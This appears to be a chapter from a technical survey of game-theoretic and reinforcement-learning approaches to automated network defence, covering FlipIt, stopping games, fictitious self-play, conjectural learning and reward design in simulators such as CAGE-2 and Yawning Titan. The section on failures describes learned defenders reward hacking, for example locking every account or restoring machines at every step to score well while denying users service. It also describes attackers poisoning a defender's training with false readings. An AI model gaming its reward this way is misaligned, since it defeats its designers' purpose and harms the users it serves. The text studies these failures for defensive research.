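*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a non-zero-sum game in which a defender announces its policy for protecting several machines before the attacker moves. Both sides have limited resources. The paper gives an algorithm for finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best one the defender could announce.

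### Takeovers that nobody notices

An intruder may hold a machine for weeks without setting off an alert, so the defender has to decide how often to clean it without knowing whether it is compromised. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. A player finds out who had control only when it moves. Its score is the fraction of time it has control, minus the cost of its moves per unit of time.

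Suppose the defender rebuilds a server every five days and the attacker retakes it every ten, on unrelated schedules. The attacker then has control for between zero and five days out of every ten, or 25% of the time on average. But if the attacker can find out when the last rebuild happened, the fixed schedule lets them break in just after each rebuild and hold the server nearly all the time.

Random timing removes this advantage. If the waiting time between rebuilds follows an exponential distribution, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best policy is then to attack at regular intervals. With rebuilds every five days on average and an attack every ten, the attacker holds the server about 43% of the time. That is worse for the defender than 25%, but the defender no longer has to keep its schedule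 secret. In experiments, adding a fixed pause before each random wait improved the defender's score, because rebuilding a server twice in quick succession is mostly wasted effort.

A defender whose moves take little enough effort can drive the attacker out altogether. If a break-in takes effort worth six hours of control to the attacker, and the defender rebuilds every five hours, even a perfectly timed attack leaves the attacker worse off. Van Dijk and colleagues see virtual machines as promising for this defense because rebuilding one from a clean image takes much less work than reinstalling a physical server. But every rebuild also interrupts users, and in FlipIt that harm has to be included in the cost of a move.

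*BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game. It uses the version with regular moves because that version models routine defensive checks. *QFlip* (2019) applies reinforcement learning to a problem the original paper left open, which is how a player should adapt its timing to what it learns during play.

### The stopping game

FlipIt has no alerts, which provide most of the information a defender has. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, include alerts in a game based on the gateway problem described earlier, where a defender works through a fixed list of increasingly severe responses. Intrusions began at random times in that problem, but in this game the attacker decides when to begin and whether to withdraw before the defender reacts.

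The game proceeds in thirty-second steps, and in each step both sides choose at the same time whether to act or continue.

- The state is 0 before an intrusion and 1 during one, and a final state ends the game.
- The attacker can act twice, once to start the intrusion and once to end it. In between, it runs scans, password guesses and exploits drawn at random from a list.
- The defender has seven responses: the three from the gateway problem and, before the final block, four that drop traffic triggering alerts at each priority level in turn. Blocking the gateway ends the game.
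- Let $l$ be the number of responses the defender has left. During an intrusion, each step has a probability $\phi_l$ of stopping the attacker, and this rises as the defender takes more responses.

Hammar's thesis gives the rewards used in the experiments:

| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Defender continues | 0 | −1 |
| Defender takes the next response | −2/*l* | +20/*l* |

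The defender gets nothing in a step where the attacker withdraws. The game is zero-sum.

These rewards penalize disruption only lightly. If the defender takes all seven responses with no attacker present, it loses $2\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac17) \approx 5.2$ points, as much as it would lose in two and a half minutes of unopposed intrusion. Blocking the gateway carries no further penalty, however long customers are locked out. In the earlier gateway problem, by contrast, the defender gave up a point for every attack-free step it lost.

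The defender sees only a count of alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees the true state, the same alerts and all the defender's past actions, so it can work out what the defender believes about the state. But it doesn't know what the defender will do in the current step, so randomising can still help the defender.

The defender's belief also depends on what it expects of the attacker:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} b_t(s) \sum_{a} \pi_A(a \mid s, b_t)\, T(s' \mid s, a^D_t, a).$$

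This is the usual belief update with the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ added. Suppose an alert is 18 times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise, as in the accounts-office example. If the defender is sure there was no intrusion at the previous step and expects one to start with probability 1% per step, the alert raises its belief that an intrusion is under way to about 15%. If it expects a start with probability 20%, the same alert raises that belief to about 82%. A defender that misjudges the attacker's habits will therefore misread even accurate alerts.

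### Thresholds for both sides

Against any fixed attacker policy, the defender again has a best response with one threshold for each number of response actions left. The proof needs the same TP2 assumption about alerts as before.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the attacker has a best response with thresholds too, but on a different quantity. Let $\pi_D(b)$ be the probability that the defender acts when its belief is $b$. With $l$ responses left,

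$$\text{stay out} \iff \pi_D(b) \ge \beta_{0,l}, \qquad \text{withdraw} \iff \pi_D(b) \ge \beta_{1,l}.$$

The attacker breaks in while the defender is unlikely to act and leaves once a reaction becomes likely. This result requires that the defender's probability of acting never falls as its belief in an intrusion rises, and that it always acts when it is certain of one. With seven responses, the defender has seven thresholds and the attacker fourteen.

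The game always has an equilibrium, generally one in which the players randomise. If the defender could always tell whether an intrusion was under way, the game would also have an equilibrium without randomisation, in which the defender responds to every intrusion and the attacker never starts one.

### Exploitability and a growing set of attackers

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the defender's loss against an attacker who best responds to the policy, minus the value of the game. In the two-by-two game with the original losses, a defender that isolates half the time loses 6.5 points to an attacker who always attacks. The game's value is 4.17, so this policy's exploitability is 2.33. Always waiting has an exploitability of 5.83, and always isolating has one of 0.83.

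*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) names exploitability as one of three open problems for learned cyber defence, along with the huge numbers of possible states and actions. A defender can score well against known attackers and still be exploitable. Suppose the defender in the two-by-two game trains only against an attacker that always attacks. It learns to isolate every time and loses 3 points, which is less than it would lose at the equilibrium. An attacker trained against this defender would stay quiet and raise the loss to 5.

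Retraining the defender against an equal mix of the original and quiet attackers doesn't change its policy. Isolating loses 4 points on average and waiting loses 5, so the defender still isolates every time. If each side trains only against the other's latest policy, the policies cycle. The defender isolates, so the attacker goes quiet. The defender then learns to wait, so the attacker attacks again and the defender returns to isolating.

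*Fictitious self-play* avoids both problems by training each side against all of the other's past policies. In each round, each side adds a new best response to its collection, and it plays by picking a policy at random from that collection. An attacker policy that is often the best response appears many times, so it gets more weight in training. In a zero-sum game like this one, the shares of attacking and isolating approach their equilibrium values of 5/12 and 5/6. The defender also needs to keep its old policies, because choosing randomly among them makes it hard to exploit.

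### The T-FP algorithm

In the stopping game, a best response is itself hard to compute. Hammar and Stadler use the threshold results to simplify the search in an algorithm called threshold fictitious self-play, or T-FP:

1. The algorithm gives both sides random thresholds.
2. It holds the attacker's policy fixed and searches for the defender's best seven thresholds with SPSA, the method of random nudges behind T-SPSA.
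3. It holds the defender's policy fixed and searches for the attacker's best fourteen thresholds in the same way.
4. It adds the new thresholds to each side's collection. Each side's policy now gives equal weight to everything in its collection, including duplicates.
5. It estimates how much either side could still gain and returns to step 2 unless the total is close to zero.

The total in step 5 is

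$$\hat\delta = J_D(\hat\pi_D, \pi_A) + J_A(\pi_D, \hat\pi_A),$$

where $J_D$ and $J_A$ are the two sides' expected total rewards and $\hat\pi_D$ and $\hat\pi_A$ are approximate best responses. At an equilibrium the exact total is zero. The estimate is only as good as the best responses in it. If the search fails to find the attack that would beat the defender, the defender looks safer than it is. An earlier version of the work, Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, used dynamic programming for this check, which relies less on luck than trial and error does.

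The alert probabilities came from 23,000 steps on an emulated network of 31 devices. Each training run covered 500 rounds and took about five hours in simulation. Hammar and Stadler repeated the training with four random seeds. After every round, they tested the current policies in 500 simulated episodes and five episodes on the digital twin.

T-FP's estimated exploitability fell to small values and levelled off after about 100 rounds. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a general-purpose method that doesn't use thresholds, converged much more slowly. HSVI, the dynamic programming method, brought its error below 5 points within an hour, and Hammar and Stadler conclude that it converges about as well as T-FP. But the two methods' errors are measured differently, and 5 points is large in a game where wasting every response loses 5.2.

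### How the learned defender did

Hammar and Stadler compared a learned defender with two fixed rules against an attacker that kept improving during training. One rule responds to any alert, and the other responds once the detection system Snort has dropped 100 packets. Both rules earned less and less reward as training went on, while the learned defender earned more.

Ranking these defenders by containment speed alone would put the worst one first. An intrusion lasted two steps on average, or about a minute, with the learned defender and three steps with the Snort rule. The worst defender, the any-alert rule, had an average close to zero, but only because it had usually gone through all its responses before an intrusion began.

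Traffic on the digital twin gives a better picture of the trade-off. The table ranks the three defenders by the share of traffic they blocked:

| Defender | Client traffic blocked | Attacker traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with T-FP | Slightly more than Snort | Most |
| Snort rule | Least | Middle |
| Any-alert rule | Most | Least |

The learned defender lost a little client traffic but stopped more of the attack, which is a good trade by most standards. Oddly, the any-alert rule ranked last at blocking attacker traffic, even though Hammar and Stadler also describe it as blocking nearly all traffic. Perhaps it often cut off the gateway before there was much attacker traffic to block.

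In the solved game, the defender's expected reward is lowest when its belief is around 25%, rather than at 50%, where it is least certain. Hammar and Stadler's explanation is that the attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so suspicious that it uses up its responses before the attack can begin.

### Attackers with more choices

The attacker in the stopping game can adapt only its timing. It doesn't choose what to do once inside, and the alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so the attacker can't imitate normal traffic or set off false alarms on purpose. A later section covers attackers who provoke needless containment. The defender is also restricted, because it must take its responses in a fixed order.

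Hammar's thesis also covers a larger game in which both sides choose actions for each machine. The attacker can scan a machine, guess passwords or exploit a vulnerability. The defender can move a machine to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it. The number of states and actions grows exponentially with the number of machines, so Hammar and Stadler break the game into parts. Machines that serve different business processes form separate games, which a computer can solve in parallel. Each of these splits further into one game per machine, in which the choice of response can be made separately from the choice of when to use it. Fictitious play on these smaller games came close to an equilibrium and clearly outperformed a leading general method.

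This works only if each machine belongs to a single process, so a server shared by several processes would have to be split into smaller virtual machines. The accounts office and the sales staff in the wholesale company could have separate games, but not if both depended on the same login server.

Attackers also acquire new techniques after a defender has been trained. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses this in CAGE-2 by putting defenders trained on the original network into an extended version where the attacker has extra actions. Nobody knows in advance how best to use those actions, so an attacker first learns by playing against the existing defenders. A behaviour tree, a branching diagram of the attack's stages, tracks the attacker's progress and supplies a reward for each advance. The defenders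 then train against the new attackers. This order matters because a defender learns little about stopping a skilled user of a new technique by training against a clumsy one.

### When the defender has the wrong model

In every game so far, both players know how likely an attack is to succeed, what alerts it causes and what the other side can do. Real defenders can be wrong about all of these. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations responded as they would to criminals who wanted money, but NotPetya was designed to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

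Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) use this case to motivate *conjectural online learning* (COL) in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. A conjecture is a guess about the rules of the game. The defender starts with a set of conjectures, which may not include the correct one, and revises the probability of each while it defends the network.

The setting is a network of up to 64 servers. The state $s$ is the number the attacker controls, and each attack adds one with probability $p_A$. The defender can recover all the servers at once, which interrupts service. Its cost in each step is

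$$c = \begin{cases} s^{p} & \text{if it continues,} \\ q - r & \text{if it recovers and there was an intrusion,} \\ q & \text{if it recovers needlessly,} \end{cases}$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are constants. The attacker again sees everything. Hammar and colleagues keep this assumption because insiders really do have such knowledge, because nobody knows in general what an attacker can see, and because it makes the game easier to solve. Even so, computing an equilibrium quickly becomes infeasible as the number of servers grows.

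The defender is uncertain about two things. One is a parameter $\theta$ of the game, such as $p_A$ or the number of clients generating false alerts. The other is how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At each step the defender does the following:

1. It reads the latest alerts and uses Bayes' rule to make conjectures that predicted them well more probable. For the parameter, this is $\rho_t(\theta) \propto P(o_t \mid \theta, b_{t-1})\,\rho_{t-1}(\theta)$, where $\rho_t$ holds the probabilities of the conjectures.
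2. It draws one conjecture about the game and one about the attacker's planning from the updated probabilities.
3. It works out what such an attacker would do in such a game, and updates its belief about the servers accordingly.
4. It searches for the best sequence of actions over the next $\ell$ steps, assuming that it will follow a simple base policy afterwards. It carries out only the first action, then starts again with the next alerts.

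The search in step 4 is called *rollout*. The defender treats the drawn conjecture as certain, so it doesn't take actions just to test whether its model is right.

### What conjectural learning guarantees

Hammar and colleagues prove that rollout never has a higher expected cost than the base policy, as long as both are judged by the conjectured model. This doesn't rule out doing worse on the real network. If the conjecture also predicts the next $\ell$ steps correctly, they get a stronger result:

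$$\lVert J_{\text{rollout}} - J^{\star} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert J_{\text{base}} - J^{\star} \rVert.$$

$J^{\star}$ is the lowest achievable cost, and the bars denote the largest gap over all beliefs. Planning further ahead shrinks the bound, but more slowly when later costs carry more weight. With γ = 0.99, planning one step ahead gives a factor of 198, and the factor drops below 1 only after 528 steps. With γ = 0.9, it does so after 29. Computation grows exponentially with $\ell$, so at high values of γ the bound is very loose for any plan that a computer could finish in time.

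They also prove that the conjectures converge to the best fit available if the true parameter stays constant. The measure of fit is

$$K(\bar\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(o \mid \theta, b)}{P(o \mid \bar\theta, b)}\right],$$

which is zero when the conjecture $\bar\theta$ predicts the observations exactly as well as the truth $\theta$ does. The proof requires, among other things, that every conjecture has some probability at the start, and that no possible observation is ruled out by all of them.

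If both sides' behaviour also settles down, the result is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. Each side then plays as well as it can given its conjectures and limited planning, and its conjectures fit what it observes as closely as any in the set it considers. If the conjectures predict everything correctly and both sides plan indefinitely far ahead, this is an ordinary equilibrium. But behaviour may never settle, as in an example Hammar and colleagues give.

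Fitting the observations also doesn't guarantee being right, because the average in the formula covers only the beliefs that arise during play. A defender that always recovers its servers at the first sign of trouble will rarely see a long intrusion, so it can stay wrong about them indefinitely.

### How it was tested

Hammar and colleagues estimated the alert probabilities from about 100,000 measurements on a digital twin with 64 servers. In simulation, a defender choosing between two guesses about the attacker's planning settled on the right one after five steps. Choosing between two guesses about the number of clients took 18 steps. The defender learned more slowly when it had more guesses to choose from, and its costs rose with the size of its errors. When the number of clients changed at every step, its guesses never settled, which is consistent with the theorem.

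In one simulation, the true probability of an attack succeeding was not among the defender's candidates. The defender considered probabilities of up to 80%, but every attack succeeded. Its conjectures still converged to the best-fitting candidates.

Another simulation let both sides keep learning best responses to each other's latest policy. Their costs oscillated, just as the two-by-two game would suggest, while COL's stayed much steadier. Hammar and colleagues also compared how long several methods took to converge:

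| Method | Attacker or model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| COL | Two guesses about planning, game known | 6.7 |
| COL | Eight guesses about planning, game known | 137 |
| COL | Planning known, 192 guesses about the game | 30 |
| COL | Four guesses about planning, 192 about the game | 195 |
| PPO | Fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| NFSP | Adaptive attacker | About 919 |
| Fictitious play | Adaptive attacker, game known | About 4,800 |

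Directly comparing NFSP, fictitious play and PPO with a method that seeks a Berk–Nash equilibrium can be misleading, because their goals and assumptions differ. NFSP and fictitious play seek a Nash equilibrium, while PPO seeks a best response to one fixed attacker. Fictitious play also assumes that the players have a correct model of the game and unlimited computing power, whereas NFSP and PPO learn offline, before the defender is in use.

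The last test ran on the twin itself. The defender saw one alert category at a time and decided whether to block the address it came from. Halfway through, the pattern of alerts changed:

| Alert | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

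Before the change, a medium alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker as from a client. Afterwards the ratio reversed, so a fixed rule for medium alerts can't be right in both periods.

The researchers compared COL with two settings of Snort, one that blocks on high-priority alerts and one on medium-priority alerts. COL and the high-priority setting blocked the least client traffic, and COL and the medium-priority setting blocked the most attacker traffic, so only COL was in the better group on both measures.

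This is good evidence that the method adapts to a change that the defender's conjectures already include. It doesn't show how the method performs when its model is wrong, because the defender's two conjectures were exactly the two patterns in the table. The attacker also didn't adapt. It attacked at every step and disguised its address.

*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) takes a related approach with neural networks. The defender infers the attacker's type from observable signals and plans for that type. It trains mostly in a learned model of the network, so it needs the actual machines only to collect data. The test network runs real exploits and imitates users, but it isn't a production network with real attackers. When the defender infers the type correctly, planning for it should work better than an equilibrium policy, which has to guard against every type at once. However, an attacker who knows how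 the defender classifies intruders could behave like a slow data thief until it is ready to destroy machines.

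## How learned defenders fail when the reward or the model is wrong

A learned defender can use new alerts to correct a wrong belief about its attacker, but not to correct a bad reward, because it is trained to maximize that reward. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, gives the example of a defender that learns to lock every account. This policy could score highly under a badly designed reward because it stops the attacker from logging in, even though it also locks out every legitimate user.

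*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at its purpose. Training can produce it without any intent to cheat, because high-scoring actions become more likely whatever the reason for their score. Hicks and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The problem can't be seen in the total reward, so they recommend also checking which machines the attacker reaches and where the defender acts.

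A defender can also fail without reward hacking. It may correctly optimize a reward in which a penalty is set too high or too low, or it may have learned something in the simulator that isn't true of real networks.

### Five rewards for one task

Bates and colleagues trained defenders on the same tasks with different rewards. Points earned under one reward mean nothing under another, so they counted compromised machines instead. They also included compromises that most simulators hide. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same time step, a reward calculated at the end of the step misses the compromise. Their score for each step is the higher of two counts:

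$$\text{score}_t = \max\left(m_t^{\text{during}},\; m_t^{\text{end}}\right).$$

If three machines are compromised during a step and the defender then cleans one, the score is 3, not 2.

The first experiments used the abstract simulator Yawning Titan, with networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines in a line. The attacker always entered at the same machine and attacked in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore one machine or place a decoy. For each reward, network size and order of moves, the researchers trained 25 defenders with PPO and ran them for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

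| Reward | What the defender gains or loses per step | Compromised machines, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | Gains 1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | Loses 1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | Loses 1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Complex dense | Also loses 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy | 6.21 |

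The best sparse reward left about a third as many machines compromised as the complex dense reward, which resembles the rewards in common simulators. The exact figure for the complex dense reward is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 6.2, while its breakdown by network size averages 7.6 and includes an impossible 8.7 compromised machines on a network of five. But the two best sparse rewards also did best with another learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, where the averages were 1.12 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 5.44 for the complex dense one.

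Both successful rewards give the defender a point for a clean network. Every episode starts with a clean network, so the defender earns reward from the beginning and has to learn how to keep earning it. The sparse negative reward works badly because total defeat becomes rarer as the defender improves, which leaves it little to learn from. To test whether positive numbers explained the success, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward on a network of ten machines, so that the defender got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The results were mostly similar, which suggests that sparsity matters more than the sign.

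They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. A learner might hardly ever receive a sparse reward in a task that starts far from its goal. A defender trained on intrusions that are already well advanced could have this problem.

### Restoring a machine at every step

When the attacker moved first in each step, the defenders trained with the two best rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps of an episode, compared with 81 steps for those trained with the complex dense reward.

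The sparse reward leads to constant restoring. The attacker takes over a machine, the defender restores it, and the network is clean at the end of the step. The defender therefore earns its point every time, for a perfect total of 100. The stricter score is 0.9 compromised machines per step, the best possible when an attack succeeds in 90% of steps. The policy is optimal by both measures, but a machine that the defender rebuilds at every step is never available to its user. These rewards include no penalty for restoring, and neither measure includes the user's lost work.

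With the same sparse positive reward, the defender was much less disruptive when it moved first. It placed decoys in 99 of 100 steps and restored almost nothing, with an average of 0.27 compromised machines. The harm done by an action that the reward penalises too little therefore depends on whether a gentler action works equally well.

The designers of CAGE-2 seem to have anticipated that a defender might restore machines endlessly. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they made the attacker's foothold permanent to prevent trivial defence strategies. This closes one loophole but adds no penalty for lost service.

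A penalty for restoring doesn't guarantee that a learned defender will restore sparingly. CAGE-4 deducts a point for each restore, yet Rice and colleagues found that only 45.6% of restores by KEEP, the contest's leading team of learned agents, were correct by KEEP's own criterion.

### When the penalty for restoring backfires

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, built it to run up to a thousand times as fast as the original. The attacker was B-line. These are averages per episode of 100 steps, except for the first row, which is per step:

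| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE-2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Privilege escalations on user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Privilege escalations on enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privilege escalations on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
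| Restores of user hosts | 62.93 | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.01 | 5.18 | 57.36 |
| All restores | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

The defender trained with the standard reward restored hosts most often, even though only that reward penalises restores. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the relative sizes of the penalties, which make one restore as bad as leaving the intruder on a user host for ten steps. The defender therefore has little immediate reason to clean user hosts, but the attacker has to pass through them to reach the servers. With the standard reward, the defender restored enterprise servers 57 times per episode, while the attacker gained high privileges on them 22 times. With the sparse positive reward, the defender used most of its restores on user hosts, and the attacker seldom got past them.

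If this explanation is right, penalizing a restore too heavily early in the attack leads to more disruption later, and on more important machines. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the restore penalty, though, because the researchers replaced the whole reward. Removing only the restore penalty from the standard reward would be a cleaner test.

The defender trained with the standard reward also scored badly on that reward. It lost an average of 0.99 points per step, or about 99 per episode, including about 86 for restores. McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE that lost only 16 to 19 points per episode, apparently with the same reward, and the CAGE-2 winner lost about 14 against B-line in the original simulator. Bates and colleagues used default training settings without tuning them. Poor training may therefore explain some of the excessive restoring, and a well-trained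 defender might have narrowed or closed the gap with the defenders trained on sparse rewards.

The gap in compromised machines was small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive reward and 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard one. The evidence from MiniCAGE is much weaker than that from Yawning Titan, although MiniCAGE is the more realistic simulator.

### Assets that the reward leaves out

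The defender trained with the sparse positive reward was worse at protecting the operational server, the one machine the attacker was trying to disrupt. Disruptions rose from 0.03 to 0.28 per episode. The attacker gained high privileges on enterprise servers about 20 fewer times per episode, but a factory manager might well decide that this doesn't justify the extra disruptions.

A likely reason is that the sparse positive reward does not distinguish between machines. The defender gains a point only if the whole network is clean and the attacker is still in the user subnet. Once a laptop is compromised, the defender gets zero whether or not the attacker also disrupts the factory. The reward therefore encourages it to restore the network to a clean state, but not to defend the most important machine first when it can't save everything.

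This can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse positive-negative reward deducts a point when the attacker disrupts the server but still led to 2.56 disruptions per episode. Bates and colleagues suspect that the defenders hadn't explored enough alternatives during training and that better settings might help. They also suggest that the best way to protect the operational server might be to sacrifice enterprise servers, which would keep the attacker stuck near its target, but they consider this untenable for a real organisation.

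The standard reward gives operational hosts the same weight as office computers, although an attacker needs fewer steps from an operational host to disrupt the server. The B-line attacker doesn't take that route, so the mistake does no harm in the contest. But a defender trained on this reward would be poorly prepared for an attacker who did, because it would have learned to treat the last machine before the target as unimportant. Similarly, the defender that Mujtaba and colleagues trained scored highly while leaving servers that the reward didn't cover almost unprotected.

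### Judging a defender by its worst episodes

An average can look good even if a defender occasionally fails disastrously. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures those failures by averaging only the worst outcomes. If $X$ is the number of compromised machines and $q_{0.95}$ is the level that only the worst 5% of episodes reach, then

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge q_{0.95}\right].$$

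Suppose a defender has one compromised machine in 95 out of 100 episodes, and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 in the other five. The overall average is 1.25, but the CVaR, the average over the worst five episodes, is 30/5 = 6. If the worst episode had 42 compromised machines instead of 12, the overall average would rise only to 1.55, while the CVaR would double to 12. The cutoff for the worst five would stay at 3, so reporting only the cutoff would miss the change.

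In MiniCAGE this measure reverses the ranking. In the worst 5% of episodes, the sparse positive reward left an average of 3.11 machines compromised, compared with 2.93 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 2.02 for the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, however, the sparse positive-negative reward was best on both measures, averaging 2.16 compromised machines in the worst 5% of episodes, compared with 6.52 for the complex dense reward.

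A company that can cope with a few infected laptops but not with a stopped factory should give the worst-case figure more weight than the average. CVaR isn't enough on its own, because this version counts every compromised machine equally. The company would also want the CVaR of lost production or user-hours, which would capture outages the defender causes.

### Who moves first

Bates and colleagues also measured how much the order of turns in a simulator matters, by training and testing defenders in three versions of Yawning Titan. In one, the attacker always moved first, and in another the defender did. In the third, the order alternated from step to step, with a random start, so the attacker sometimes acted twice before the defender could respond. These are the average numbers of compromised machines on the 50-machine network:

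| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating, random start | Best training run, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 | 27.67 |
| Complex dense | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 | 27.34 |

Nearly every training run with a sparse reward found the best possible policy when the order was fixed, but when the order alternated, the average run with either sparse reward lost at least a third of the network. No run with a dense reward did well in the alternating setting. A few sparse-reward runs kept average losses below one machine, so good policies exist there, but PPO often failed to find them, and an organisation that trained only one defender could easily get a bad one.

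McFadden and colleagues tested defenders in MiniCAGE when the order of moves changed after training. A defender trained to move first lost 17.2 points when it moved first and 72.7 when the attacker did. Training with the attacker moving first was safer, with losses of 15.8 points in the same order and 21.0 when the defender moved first. The first defender had probably learned to rely on acting before each attack, which no real defender can count on.

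Researchers can easily overlook whether the attacker or the defender acts first. Bates and colleagues describe attacker-first as the standard order in CAGE-2, while McFadden and colleagues describe defender-first as the original order, although three people worked on both papers.

### Errors in the simulator

A defender can also learn from programming mistakes. Emerson and colleagues found several in the original CAGE-2 software:

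- Only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- On certain machines, the defender's observations often failed to show that the attacker had broken in.
- The defender couldn't remove one type of decoy, called Femitter, after placing it.
- The simulator mistook a decoy file server for a decoy web server.

If the reward doesn't penalize a break-in, training gives a defender no incentive to prevent it. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned. The CAGE-2 runner-up may be an example. Kiely and colleagues observed it placing many Femitter decoys against B-line, and the bug may have made that decoy more attractive, but this is a guess. Kiely and colleagues also explain that decoys stall the scripted attackers because the attackers keep exploiting fake ports. A human intruder would probably give up on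 a fake port sooner, so the strategy may have succeeded partly because the attackers were scripted.

Flawed scoring can make a defender look much worse even when its effect on the network hasn't changed. In CAGE-4, if a defender orders an action while its previous one is still running, the simulator silently ignores the order but still deducts a point if it was a restore. The two leading learned defenders check whether they are busy before acting. Rice and colleagues switched off that check for one of them, H-MARL Expert, and the actions carried out on the simulated network were identical at every step. But it lost 146 more points per episode, which more than doubled its total loss.

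Other errors appear only when the defender runs outside the simulator. In their cyber-range test, Nyberg and colleagues assumed that the defender's actions always succeed, but the simulated users sometimes turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers had also planned to let the defender remove user accounts, but they dropped the idea because the attacker mostly took over the root account, and removing that account breaks the machine. A defender trained on the original plan might have learned to respond to attacks by breaking machines.

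The attacker is part of the model too, and small changes in its behaviour can greatly increase a defender's losses. A MiniCAGE defender that McFadden and colleagues trained against B-line lost 19 points against it and 104 against Meander. Training against both attackers lowered the loss against Meander to 79 but raised the loss against B-line to 40. In CAGE-4, Rice and colleagues adjusted the standard attacker to gain root access faster, return to machines it already held and concentrate on damaging services. The average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert. *Trident* (2026) generated attack policies that raised one defender's loss from 202 to 2,084 points.

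### Provoking the defender into an outage

An attacker who knows that a defender isolates suspicious machines can deliberately trigger that response to disrupt the business. Suppose the intruder in the wholesale company can't break into the order server but wants to stop sales. From the accounts-office workstation, the intruder could repeatedly fail to log in to the server as an administrator, or copy a well-known piece of malware onto a shared folder there. If two alerts are enough to make the defender rebuild the server, the sales staff lose two hours of work. The attack takes the intruder a few seconds and can be repeated when the server comes back.

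False alarms are common enough to make a forged one harder to spot. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put the rate of false positive alerts between 20% and 32%.

Collecting more alerts of the same kind doesn't protect the defender. In the earlier workstation example, an intruder set off an alert in 60% of steps and a clean machine in 3.3%, and two alerts raised the belief from 5% to about 95%. That calculation left out forgery. Now suppose the order server has a 5% chance of being compromised, a 5% chance of being clean while an intruder elsewhere forges alerts about it, and a 90% chance of being clean with no forgery. If forged alerts are as frequent as real ones, the belief after two alerts is

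$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6^2}{0.05 \times 0.6^2 + 0.05 \times 0.6^2 + 0.90 \times 0.033^2} \approx 0.49.$$

If an intruder could be forging the alerts, further alerts can never raise the defender's confidence that the server is compromised above 50%, because they support compromise and forgery equally. The defender needs evidence that the intruder can't easily fake, such as a direct examination of the server's memory and files. If its model doesn't include forgery, the defender will be 95% confident without justification and will have no reason to check.

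Researchers have tested several ways of misleading learned defenders, though not this exact attack. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) ran such tests on an emulated network of 100 machines. The defender could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move a critical server or do nothing. It lost reward when the attacker took over machines or when machines could no longer reach the server.

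The attacker interfered with the defender's training. It knew only part of the network and had no access to the defender's neural network, so it proceeded indirectly:

1. It trained its own substitute defender on the part of the network it could see.
2. At each step of the real defender's training, it used the substitute to predict the best next action.
3. It then searched for false readings that would make that action look as bad as possible. Some made clean machines appear compromised, and others made compromised machines appear clean.
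4. It inserted up to two false readings of each kind. It could falsify only a short list of machines, at most eight in one direction and two in the other.

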